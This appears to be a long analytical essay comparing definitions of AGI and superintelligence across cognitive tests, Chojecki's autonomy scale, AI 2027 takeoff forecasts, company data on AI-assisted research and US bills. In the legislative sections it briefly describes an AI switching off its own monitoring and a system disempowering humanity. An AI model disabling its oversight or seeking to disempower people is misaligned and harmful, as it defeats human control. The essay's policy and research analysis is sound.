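The hit rate is the share of real matches the person notices, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other letters wrongly reported as matches. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Guessing gives a *d′* of 0, while 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms give a *d′* of about 2, because those two rates lie one standard deviation above and below the middle of the curve.

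Someone who can easily repeat four letters may still fail the 3-back task, because it requires them to compare and update three letters while remembering them. The value of *n* is therefore not the number of items a person can hold.

### Why a million tokens is not a million items

It makes little sense to say that a context window of a million tokens is 250,000 times as large as a human working memory of four items, partly because the units differ. One item in a person's mind might be the plot of *Hamlet*, which takes many tokens to write down.

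A language model's context window is more like a book open in front of a reader than like the reader's working memory. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) explains that at each step, the model gives every earlier position a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of what those positions contain. Nothing in the window disappears, but information from the wrong positions can get into the average.

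A person who took the 6-back test with all the letters written out would make hardly any mistakes, because they could just count back six places. A language model always has the letters written out, so if it fails, forgetting them cannot be the cause.

### Experiments on holding and updating items

Gong gave n-back tests to 15 language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each sequence had 24 letters, including four lures, and came after an instruction and three solved examples. The models saw the correct answers for all earlier letters, so one mistake could not lead to the next. Each model did 1,000 test sequences for each value of *n*. Each percentage below is the accuracy that a given *d′* implies for a model that is equally accurate on matches and non-matches, so guessing gives 50 percent.

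| Task | Median of 15 models | Largest model, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 1-back | *d′* = 2.57 (90 percent) | *d′* = 4.28 (98 percent) |
| 4-back | *d′* = 0.91 (68 percent) | *d′* = 1.29 (74 percent) |
| 6-back | *d′* = 0.52 (60 percent) | *d′* = 1.15 (72 percent) |

The mistakes also resembled human ones. In the 2-back task, the median model wrongly reported a match for 79 percent of the lures one place off but for only 4 percent of the other non-matching letters.

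Gong trained a simple classifier to distinguish lures from real matches using a model's internal activity. In the 2-back task, it correctly identified 95 percent of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches, so the model had the information but did not use it. When Gong partly erased the identity of the irrelevant letters from this activity, *d′* rose in 42 of 43 comparisons. Qwen2.5-14B's score in the 3-back task rose from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than its unaided score in the 2-back task. This is good evidence that the models' problem is interference between items rather than limited capacity, although the method isn't a practical remedy because the experimenter has to know which letter matters.

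Misunderstanding the task can't explain most of the decline. An earlier experiment had put GPT-3.5's working memory limit at about three, but *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) objects that weak models often do a different n-back task from the one in the instructions, while GPT-3.5 tends to start correctly and then drift. Gong checked which rule best fitted each model's answers, and it was the right one in 76 of 90 cases. The exceptions were all small models at 4-back or above.

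The models in this experiment are small and older, and they had to answer immediately. A frontier model that could write down the last six letters before answering would surely do better, as would a person with a pencil.

### Experiments on long contexts

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Six of its tasks require the model to keep track of a changing situation, and six require it to learn a pattern, such as a chess player's style, from many examples. Most long-context tests instead require the model to find a fact in the text.

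The simplest tracking task is the game with balls under cups. If a ball starts under cup 1, and the dealer swaps cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3, the ball ends up under cup 3. A player following that ball only has to remember which cup it is under now, even after thousands of swaps. But avoiding mistakes gets harder as the number of swaps grows. A player who handles each relevant swap correctly 99.9 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 of them without an error.

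With inputs of 512,000 tokens, the frontier models found facts almost perfectly. But on the cups task, a similar game with piles of coins and a simulated stock market, they were often no better than naive strategies such as guessing, and sometimes worse. Across all twelve tasks, some models lost up to 80 percent of their score as the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The models also got worse at learning patterns, although more examples should have made this easier.

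These conditions were strict. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use computer code, although a few lines would solve the cup game, and gave thinking models an extra 16,000 tokens for reasoning. That is far too few to write out every swap in a very long game, and some models ran out halfway through, but doubling the allowance to 32,000 helped little. The ban on code seems fair in a test of working memory, because people can't use a computer in the n-back test either, but it is too harsh for predicting how useful a model is at work.

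Poor retrieval explains only part of such declines. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports an experiment on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, in which unrelated essays separated the evidence from the question. Up to about 30,000 tokens, the models found the evidence nearly as well as they did without the essays, but their accuracy in solving the problems fell sharply.

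Longer inputs can also make models invent things. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and all of them did worse on the longer documents. GLM 4.5 Air made up answers about things not in the documents 3 percent of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12 percent at 128,000. The position of a fact matters too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, two of the three models in *General Decision Models* (2026), were least accurate when the relevant sentence was near the middle of the text, even at 16,000 tokens or fewer.

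In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), frontier models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did quite well on several basic tasks at a length of about 128,000 tokens. Their results fell sharply only when the tasks became harder, so length alone does not reliably predict whether a model will fail.

### Do current models have superhuman working memory?

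Language models have more working memory than people if the term means how much text is available at once, which is how Scientific American uses it. The 512,000 tokens in the test by Yen and colleagues are roughly four novels, and nobody could read that much and then find almost any detail in it from memory. Having that much text available helps anyone who needs to check a long contract.

In psychology, working memory includes manipulating items as well as holding them, and the case that models can manipulate them is much weaker. In the n-back experiment, models mixed up six letters that were in their input, and in the tracking tasks, frontier models lost track of balls. Neither experiment gave human volunteers the same test, so the comparison with people is indirect. Yen and colleagues say that a person with enough time could solve all the tracking tasks perfectly, which is plausible but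 untested.

Models probably store far more than people but use it less reliably. A longer context window does not make them more reliable, so its size is poor evidence that a system is close to superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that a larger working memory might allow a mind to grasp more complex relationships, but this depends on using all the items in memory together, which models do badly.

### Is a human test battery fair to machines?

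People who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, so a single good result is evidence of a person's broader ability. This need not hold for machines. A language model with an IQ score above 100 may lack other abilities we would expect of a person with that score, and it may not solve the puzzles in the way the test assumes.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They admit that the link between reasoning and other abilities may not hold for AI systems, so they give reasoning no more weight than the others. They also test the abilities separately instead of inferring one from another. To catch memorised answers, they suggest rewording the questions, and they usually treat a good score on a public dataset as necessary but not sufficient. These precautions are sensible, but they don't establish that a test measures the same thing in a machine as in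 a person. GPT-5's results give reason to doubt that it does. Psychologists treat working memory for text and for sounds as parts of a single broad ability because people who do well at one tend to do well at the other, but GPT-5 got full marks for the first and none for the second.

The battery also requires abilities that are hardly essential to general intelligence. A deaf professor would lose most or all of the ten points for hearing and a few more for working memory, but nobody would doubt her general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they are defining human-level versatility in a machine, and a machine that can't hear is less versatile. That is a defensible use of "AGI", though not the only one.

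*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with using an outside theory that its proponents cannot revise to suit themselves. However, they still had to choose how to adapt the tests, weight the domains and combine the scores, and these choices greatly affect the result. On knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics alone, GPT-5 has 29 of 30 points. If we took the geometric mean of the ten scores instead of adding them, its total would be zero, because it scored zero on long-term storage. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their equal weights are one option among many and that the total can mislead. They recommend publishing all ten scores, which seems clearly right.

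A deeper disagreement is about workarounds. Programmers often paste a whole codebase into the context window because the model cannot remember it from the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", the use of a strength to compensate for a weakness. They argue that it is expensive, can overload the model's attention and will not work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Someone who defines AGI by results could answer that people also keep diaries, and that a machine that does a job with a workaround can still do the job. If the workaround fails, a test of results will show this. I expect the two approaches to agree about a machine that has to work for months on one project, and to disagree mainly about shorter tasks.

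### The four test machines

The fast machine would get all ten points for speed and do well on the tests of fluency, because 60 seconds is equivalent to 100 minutes for it. It is still not an AGI under this definition, nor is it a superintelligence. It only matches the median adult, who would lose points on calculus and Raven's matrices, and extra speed cannot make up for points missing in other domains. With weeks of study, equivalent to some years for a person, it might qualify as an AGI.

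If "human level" means the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult, the large-memory machine is an AGI. Its 10,000-item working memory earns it no more points than an ordinary human one would. It is not a superintelligence, because it has a large lead over humans in only one domain rather than a lead in virtually all of them.

The self-improving machine almost exactly fits Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of recursive AI if its successors are markedly better, but it scores too low in other areas to be an AGI.

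The fixed machine is a superintelligence and, because every test in the battery is a cognitive task, also an AGI. It counts as recursive AI too if having the ability without using it is enough. However, one of the tasks is to remember a story for two days, so the machine has to store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might take the form of a module that continually adjusts the model's weights. If the fixed machine worked like that, its owners could prevent it from redesigning itself, but they would have to let its weights change a little every day. If they froze it completely, it would lose its ten points for storage and no longer be an AGI.

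## Self-improvement as a requirement, and what AI developers report

Hendrycks and colleagues gave self-improving AI its own category, outside their definitions of AGI and superintelligence. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, requires self-improvement for both. The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the energy they can extract. Chojecki's Autonomous AI (AAI) scale ranks AI systems from AAI-0 (fixed automation, such as a script that copies figures from one program to another) to AAI-5 (superintelligence). The paper is theoretical, and its only worked results use invented numbers.

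### The requirements for AAI-5

Chojecki scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination, physical action, accuracy of its beliefs, and economic throughput. A weighted geometric mean combines them into one index:

$$C = \left(\prod_x x^{w_x}\right)^{1/W}$$

Here *x* is the score on an axis, *w* is its weight and *W* is the sum of the weights. Because the formula multiplies the scores, a weak one does a lot of damage. Two equally weighted scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give an index of 0.3, while their ordinary average is 0.5. A zero on any axis makes the whole index zero. Self-revision, which covers changes a system makes to its own model or way of working, is one of the axes and has the largest weight. A system that never changes itself therefore has an index of zero, however good it is at everything else. (Chojecki's invented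 example gives an agent with no self-revision an index of 0.40, which his formula doesn't allow.)

The speed of improvement has its own measure, the self-improvement coefficient:

$$\kappa = \frac{dC}{dR}$$

*R* measures the total resources the system has used, such as computing time. If the index rises from 0.50 to 0.52 while the system uses 10 units, κ (kappa) is 0.002 per unit.

The index cannot go above 1, so gains near the top look small even when they are hard to achieve. Chojecki corrects for this by rescaling it with either −ln(1 − *C*), which rises by the same amount each time the distance to a perfect score halves, or ln(*C*/(1 − *C*)), which rises by the same amount each time the odds double.

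To reach AAI-5, a system must meet all of these conditions:

- It beats groups of human experts, or the best existing software, in every family of tasks by a statistically clear margin.
- Its improvement per unit of resources, on the stretched scale, does not slow down in at least 80 percent of the families and slows only a little in the others.
- It scores at least 0.9 for coordination, accuracy of beliefs and economic throughput, and for physical action if it has a body.
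- It scores at least 0.8 for innovation, which depends on how many useful tools it adds and how many successful revisions it makes each month.
- Its index is two fixed steps above that of an AAI-4 system. If the AAI-4 index is 0.90 and each step divides the remaining distance to 1 by about 2.7, the system needs 0.986.

The margin over the experts is

$$m = \frac{q_A - q_H}{\sigma}$$

where *q* is the average quality of the work of the AI (*A*) and of the humans (*H*), and σ (sigma) is the standard error of the difference. Chojecki suggests a minimum of 2. This measures how certain the lead is, not how large it is. Suppose an AI averages 0.81 and the experts 0.80, and the difference varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 tasks, *m* is 0.5 and the AI fails. With 400 tasks, *m* is 2 and it passes, although its lead is the same one point in a hundred. Like the top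 level of Google DeepMind's 2023 scale, this condition accepts a very small lead.

Whether a system meets the condition on improvement depends on the choice of scale. Suppose a system's index goes from 0.50 to 0.75 to 0.875 as it uses the same amount of resources twice. On the ordinary scale, the second gain is half the first. On the first stretched scale, the two gains are equal, so the system passes. On the second, they are 1.10 and 0.85, so it fails. Chojecki wants evaluators to publish which scale they use, which makes cheating harder but doesn't settle which scale is right. Chalmers had the same difficulty with his argument for an intelligence explosion. Chojecki also describes AAI-5 as requiring accelerating improvement, but a constant rate meets the formal condition.

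On this scale, AGI requires self-improvement too. AAI-2 requires at least a week of measurable improvement in one domain, and AAI-4, or "Full AGI", requires improvement at or above a set rate across domains. Superintelligence also requires a lead over expert groups, higher scores, and a rate of improvement that doesn't fall. Oddly, a system with an index of 0.999 cannot keep up the rate required for AAI-4, because it has almost nothing left to gain.

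The memory score depends on how long a system retains information and how well it retrieves it. An additional test for AAI-2 and AAI-3 requires the working memory of a median human. Speed seems to count as part of economic throughput, which is tasks per hour divided by cost per hour. The hours cancel out, leaving tasks per dollar, so a slow, cheap system can score the same as a fast, expensive one.

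Chojecki also proves that an AAI-3 system, which he calls a "baby AGI", will reach AAI-5 after using a finite amount of resources. This result depends largely on his assumptions. He assumes that every score below its threshold keeps rising by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources, so a score that is 0.2 short and gains at least 0.01 per unit will reach its threshold within 20 units. Thorstad objects to the intelligence explosion on the grounds that such gains shrink, and a proof that assumes they don't cannot rebut his objection. Chojecki also assumes that κ keeps rising however many resources the system uses, which can't be true forever because the index would pass its maximum of 1. This assumption might hold for long enough, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

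### AI 2027: research first, everything else later

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, treat self-improvement as a route to superintelligence. Their forecast supports *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent soon afterwards. They assume that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and that nobody increases the computing power used for training after that.

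| Milestone | Definition | Speed of software progress | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply | 5 times | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply | 25 times | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better at AI research than the best human | 250 times | November 2027 |
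| Artificial superintelligence | Is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | April 2028 |

The third column compares the company's rate of progress with help from AI to its rate without it. At 5 times, the company makes as much progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI.

"Faster and cheaply" means that, with 5 percent of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing its tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Speed is a criterion for the superhuman coder and for both kinds of AI researcher, but by speed Kokotajlo and Lifland mean how long a task takes, not how fast the agent thinks.

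They also quantify "vastly better". The superintelligent researcher's lead over the best human researcher, counted in doublings, must be twice the best researcher's lead over the company's median researcher. If the best researcher's work is worth eight times the median researcher's, that lead is three doublings, so the AI must be six doublings above the best researcher, which makes its work worth 64 times as much. The definition of superintelligence applies a similar rule to every cognitive task, comparing the system with the best and the median professional in each field. This definition is demanding, but it is based on performance and doesn't require the system to have improved itself.

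The multipliers explain why the forecast is so fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people alone would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. This would take nine months at 25 times the normal speed and four weeks at 250 times. In the forecast, the speed rises along the way, and the median dates for the two milestones are four months apart.

In the forecast, the superhuman coder makes progress only five times faster, even though coding itself becomes about 100 times faster. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

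Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that most of these numbers are guesses. Their median estimate for how long people working alone would need for the last step, from superintelligent researcher to superintelligence, is 95 years, with an 80 percent interval from 2.4 years to a million years. The 80 percent interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

A revised version, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the median forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later. Between the superintelligent AI researcher and superintelligence, it also added an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which many people would call AGI. In this sequence, an AI becomes vastly better than people at AI research before it matches them at everything else. The ability to improve AI would therefore be a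 sign that AGI is coming, rather than an ability unique to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project warns that its estimate of general ability from research ability is very rough.

In the revised model, a fast takeoff usually requires each doubling of AI capability to take less time than the one before. Whether this happens depends mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. If AI systems get better at this faster than new ideas get harder to find, progress accelerates. Otherwise, progress may stall until the company gets more computing power. Thorstad raises the same question about intelligence in general. Lifland puts the chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence at 30 percent within one year and 60 percent within three. Kokotajlo considers the model the best available but trusts it less on takeoff speed than on when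 automated coding will arrive.

### How a short interval merges the two terms

In the 2025 forecast, the median dates for the superhuman AI researcher and for superintelligence are nine months apart. Someone who expects such a short interval has little practical reason to distinguish AGI from superintelligence, and will naturally use "AGI" to include everything that comes soon after it. For example, if a parliament starts work on an AI law when AGI arrives and takes two years to pass it, and superintelligence follows within nine months, the law will be out of date before it takes effect unless its drafters wrote it for superintelligence from the start. If the interval were 30 years, parliament could deal with AGI first.

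AI companies have helped to link AGI and superintelligence. In February 2023, OpenAI wrote that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. That May, its leaders described superintelligence as future systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. The two are separate ideas in these statements, but self-improvement connects them and makes the gap between them look short.

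Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, went further in July 2025, writing that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly for now, and that superintelligence was in sight. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because slow improvement could continue for decades or level off, as in Chalmers's example of gains that halve each time.

More recently, companies have begun to discuss recursive self-improvement (RSI) directly. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described RSI as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it. Discussing RSI is clearer than discussing AGI, because the contribution of a company's models to its research can be measured, at least roughly, while nobody agrees on what would count as AGI.

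The forecasts are a poor reason to merge the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence". The interval between the two may last months or most of a century, so we need a separate term for each.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) contain most of the published figures on AI doing AI research. Mythos Preview is a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

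| Company | What it measured | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code written by Claude | Over 80 percent in May 2026, low single digits before February 2025 | Attribution of each line by the company's own software |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Counting lines |
| Anthropic | Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI | 4 times (median answer) | Poll of 130 research staff in March 2026 |
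| Anthropic | Speedup of code that trains a small AI model | About 3 times in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 | The same test for each new model |
| Anthropic | How often the model chose a better next step than a researcher | 51 percent in November 2025, 64 percent in April 2026 | 129 real cases, with Claude as the judge |
| OpenAI | Agent running time per human workday | 3.1 workdays in mid-August 2026 | Hours of running time divided by eight |
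| OpenAI | Successful 4-to-8-hour tasks that needed human intervention | Over half, in the six months to July 2026 | An AI classifier that reviewed agent sessions |

Each company measured itself, and both have an interest in appearing advanced, though they also publish many of the caveats. The figures are most convincing where the test was fixed in advance, and the training-code test is the best example. Every model gets the same starting code and must pass the same correctness checks, so the comparison between models is fair. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic cautions that the 52-fold speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was and doesn't mean real training has become 52 times faster.

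The result on choosing the next step is weaker than it looks because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher was about to take a wrong turn, which made the human choice easy to beat. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, Claude's judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher's choice about 42 percent of the time. That is worse than the researcher, but not bad for a task that supposedly requires human judgment.

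OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays means that agents ran for about 25 hours for every eight hours a person worked, but an agent can run for hours without achieving much. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes, the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Ramez Naam's doubt about large numbers of parallel agents also applies here. More agents mean more attempts, but the attempts help only if somebody has chosen the right problem.

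Humans still mostly choose which problems to research. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and very little of it was high-level planning. The company says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) says could set its own research questions.

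The most complete example of AI doing research is a project Anthropic published in April 2026. Agents based on Claude worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of a performance gap they closed. At 0 percent, the strong model would do no better than its weak supervisor, and at 100 percent, it would do as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A clear score also makes a problem much easier for an agent that can try things hundreds of times, and many research problems don't have one.

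### How much faster is the research as a whole?

Anthropic's engineers merge 8 times as much code as in 2024, and its researchers estimate that they produce 4 times as much work as they would without AI. These figures don't measure how fast research is progressing. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August 2026 Risk Report described its AI research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

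These numbers are compatible. Anthropic says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, since they measure quantity, not quality, and it suspects that the staff estimates are too high. METR, a research group that tests AI models, makes a similar point in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of an earlier Risk Report. It cites its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

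Some of the extra work is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of software error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Without Claude, the company would probably have left the errors unfixed, so the estimate does not mean that it saved four years of work.

Bottlenecks also account for part of the difference. Anthropic reports that its engineers now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other limits disappear. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power, so AI agents don't account for all of the increase.

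Of these figures, "less than twice as fast" is the most useful for judging the *AI 2027* milestones, because it is closest to what Kokotajlo and Lifland mean by their multiplier. Their superhuman coder has a multiplier of 5. By Anthropic's estimate, its models were well short of that in August 2026, even though they wrote most of the company's code.

Anthropic argues that AI progress could become much faster even without brilliant ideas from Claude, because most of it is incremental. Researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Major new ideas, such as the Transformer architecture that current language models use, arrive years apart. If people only had to set the direction, and this were less than a tenth of the work, they could steer far more research. By the formula for time spent waiting, completely automating the rest would make research at least ten times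 faster.

This is a reasonable argument about what could happen, but current results fall well short of it. If nine-tenths of the work can be automated and research is still less than twice as fast, then AI has sped up that part by less than about 2.3 times on average. Either the models still need a lot of help with it, or computing power and reviewing are holding it back. The need for help may shrink quickly, but better models alone will not remove the limits set by computing power and reviewing.

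Anthropic also cites METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete on their own, based on how long the task takes a person. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes. A year later the figure was an hour and a half, and a year after that, 12 hours. If it keeps doubling every four months, as it has recently, it would reach 96 hours by March 2027, or more than two working weeks. The models complete tasks of these measured lengths only half the time, and METR has nearly run out of tasks long enough to test them. Even so, the trend is a good reason not to assume that the limits of 2026 will last.

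### Does partial self-improvement count?

AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI, but few people would call them superintelligent. A definition of superintelligence that requires self-improvement therefore needs a threshold for how much of that work a system must do itself.

Chojecki has such a rule. He divides each change into three stages (proposing it, implementing it and validating it), estimates the share of each stage that the AI did without people, and averages the three shares to get an autonomy factor between 0 and 1. One Anthropic employee says that people currently have the ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them. If the models did all of the implementing and validating but none of the proposing, the factor would be two-thirds.

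He then subtracts whatever gain an unchanged copy made over the same period from the agent's improvement, and multiplies the result by this factor. In his example, an agent adds a new indexing tool and its score rises from 0.78 to 0.84, while the unchanged copy rises from 0.78 to 0.80. The new tool therefore accounts for 0.04 of the gain. With an autonomy factor of 0.9, the agent gets credit for 0.036. None of the company figures above includes such a comparison, so they can't show how much of Claude's or GPT's progress came from the models themselves and how much from people, data and chips.

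A system that gets some credit under this rule has improved itself to some degree. Today's systems might well qualify, which would make a criterion that accepts any degree of self-improvement too easy to meet. Requiring complete autonomy would make the criterion too hard to meet. OpenAI wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision. A future version that outperformed every laboratory in the world could fail the criterion only because its owners, out of caution, still chose its research goals.

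A threshold for overall progress, such as 25 times the normal speed, avoids both problems, but it measures the company as well as the system. The same AI would speed up research less at a company that was short of chips, and a superintelligence that wasn't used for research would not speed it up at all. METR (2025) separates an AI's ability from the speedup that may follow in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey asked forecasters to suppose that AI matches top human researchers by 2027, and then to estimate the chance that AI progress becomes more than three times as fast.

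Self-improvement is more useful as a warning sign of superintelligence than as a criterion for it. If AI develops in the order the AI Futures Project expects, self-improvement will be visible before AGI and superintelligence. METR's review adds that AI could speed up research a lot before automating it completely, which could matter for safety whatever we call the systems.

### The four test machines

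The fast machine is more than 30 times as fast as a person, but it has the ability of a median adult, which is far below that of the best coder at an AI company, so it is not a superhuman coder. It is not AAI-5 either, because it doesn't beat groups of experts. Its speed would improve its score for economic throughput only if it also made each task cheaper.

The large-memory machine gets almost no benefit from its 10,000 items. Chojecki's memory score depends on how long a system remembers things and how well it finds them again, and his working memory test requires only the human median. The *AI 2027* milestones do not mention memory.

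The self-improving machine fits the *AI 2027* scenario best. If it is better than the best human researcher, runs fast enough and is cheap enough to copy, it is a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps a superintelligent one. In this scenario its successors would be superintelligences, though it is not one itself. On Chojecki's scale it could reach AAI-2, which requires self-improvement in only one domain, but not AAI-4, which requires the skill of human professionals in every family of tasks.

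Kokotajlo and Lifland would count the fixed machine as a superintelligence if its lead over the best professionals is large enough. On Chojecki's scale, its index is zero because it never revises itself, so it can reach AAI-1 at most. That is the level of AutoGPT, a program from 2023 that had a language model work through tasks in a loop. The scale may measure autonomy well, but it is a poor guide to intelligence, because it puts a machine better than every human research group on the same level as AutoGPT.

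The ban might achieve less than the owners hope. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its most capable model, Astra, to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but experiments with other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power. The owners of a fixed machine could likewise leave it unchanged for years while using their spare chips to build its replacement.

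## Superintelligence in American bills, a petition and an executive order

A bill in the US Senate also makes self-modification a condition of superintelligence, though in a much weaker form than Chojecki's scale. Definitions matter more in a law than in a forecast, because companies have to know whether the law covers them and courts may have to decide. Four American texts from 2025 and 2026 give the word a meaning:

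- The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, is a bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would make developers submit their most powerful systems to a testing program in the Department of Energy.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on other advanced AI.
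- The Statement on Superintelligence is a petition that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, published in October 2025.
- The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) is an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

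None of the four definitions mentions thinking speed or working memory.

### Three conditions in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Under S. 2938, an artificial superintelligence is AI that has all three of these characteristics:

1. It can work well on its own for long periods, pursuing broad goals in open-ended environments.
2. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", including decision-making, learning and adapting.
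3. It may have the capacity to "independently modify or enhance its own functions" and could plausibly escape human control by doing so, which poses grave and unprecedented risks to humanity.

AI that "can easily be modified" to have all three also counts.

A system can meet the third condition if it might have the capacity to modify itself, even if it hasn't done so and can't do so now. The modification need not be an improvement. A program that switched off its own monitoring would have changed its functions and escaped oversight without becoming more capable. The clause is about losing control of a machine, and an intelligence explosion is only one way that could happen.

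It is unclear whether the words about risk are an additional requirement. If they are, officials would have to show that a system is dangerous before calling it superintelligent, and no harmless system could qualify. If they only describe what self-modification leads to, they add nothing to the definition.

The phrase "domains or tasks" is also ambiguous. Suppose there are 10 tasks in law, 10 in medicine and 80 in office work. A machine that can do only the office work matches people on 80 percent of the tasks but in only one of the three domains. The "or" suggests that matching people on the tasks is enough.

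Very little in S. 2938 depends on the label "superintelligence". The duties apply to any system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the system can do. Its developer must take part in the testing program and hand over code, training data or model weights on request, or pay a fine of at least $1 million a day. The program would help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent, and it would prepare options for that case, including nationalisation. A loose definition does little harm there, because at worst officials would write a report about a system that turned out to be less capable than they thought.

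### Two alternatives in the Sanders-Casar bill

The definition in the Sanders-Casar bill helps determine what is a crime. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Under this bill, a system is an artificial superintelligence if it passes either of two tests, one of its performance compared with people's and one of whether it could destroy or disempower humanity. The sponsors changed the wording of both tests between announcing the bill on 3 September and introducing it on 23 September. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has the earlier wording. The press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* has the later wording.

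| | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Matches or exceeds that of humans | Exceeds that of humans |
| Range | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Danger | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
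| Systems that someone could easily modify to qualify | Included | Not mentioned |

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's text much as the later press release does. The sponsors were inconsistent even on 3 September, when a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence", which leaves out those that only match it.

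Dropping "match" changes the definition little, because the bill would count even a tiny advantage over people. The choice of reference group matters far more, and neither version specifies one. A system could exceed the median adult in most domains long before it exceeds the best specialists.

A system could pass the second test without general intelligence. If skill at breaking into computers were enough to disempower humanity, a system with that skill would pass even if it were bad at everything else. The test covers the possibility, raised in If Anyone Builds It, that superiority on one or two dimensions might give a machine a decisive advantage over people. This makes sense in a bill about danger, but nobody can run the test by letting a system try to disempower humanity. Regulators would have to infer the result from safer experiments.

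The part of the test about the government is easier to meet than the rest, since about 96 percent of humanity lives outside the United States. The earlier word "undermining" was even looser and might have covered a system that was only good at propaganda.

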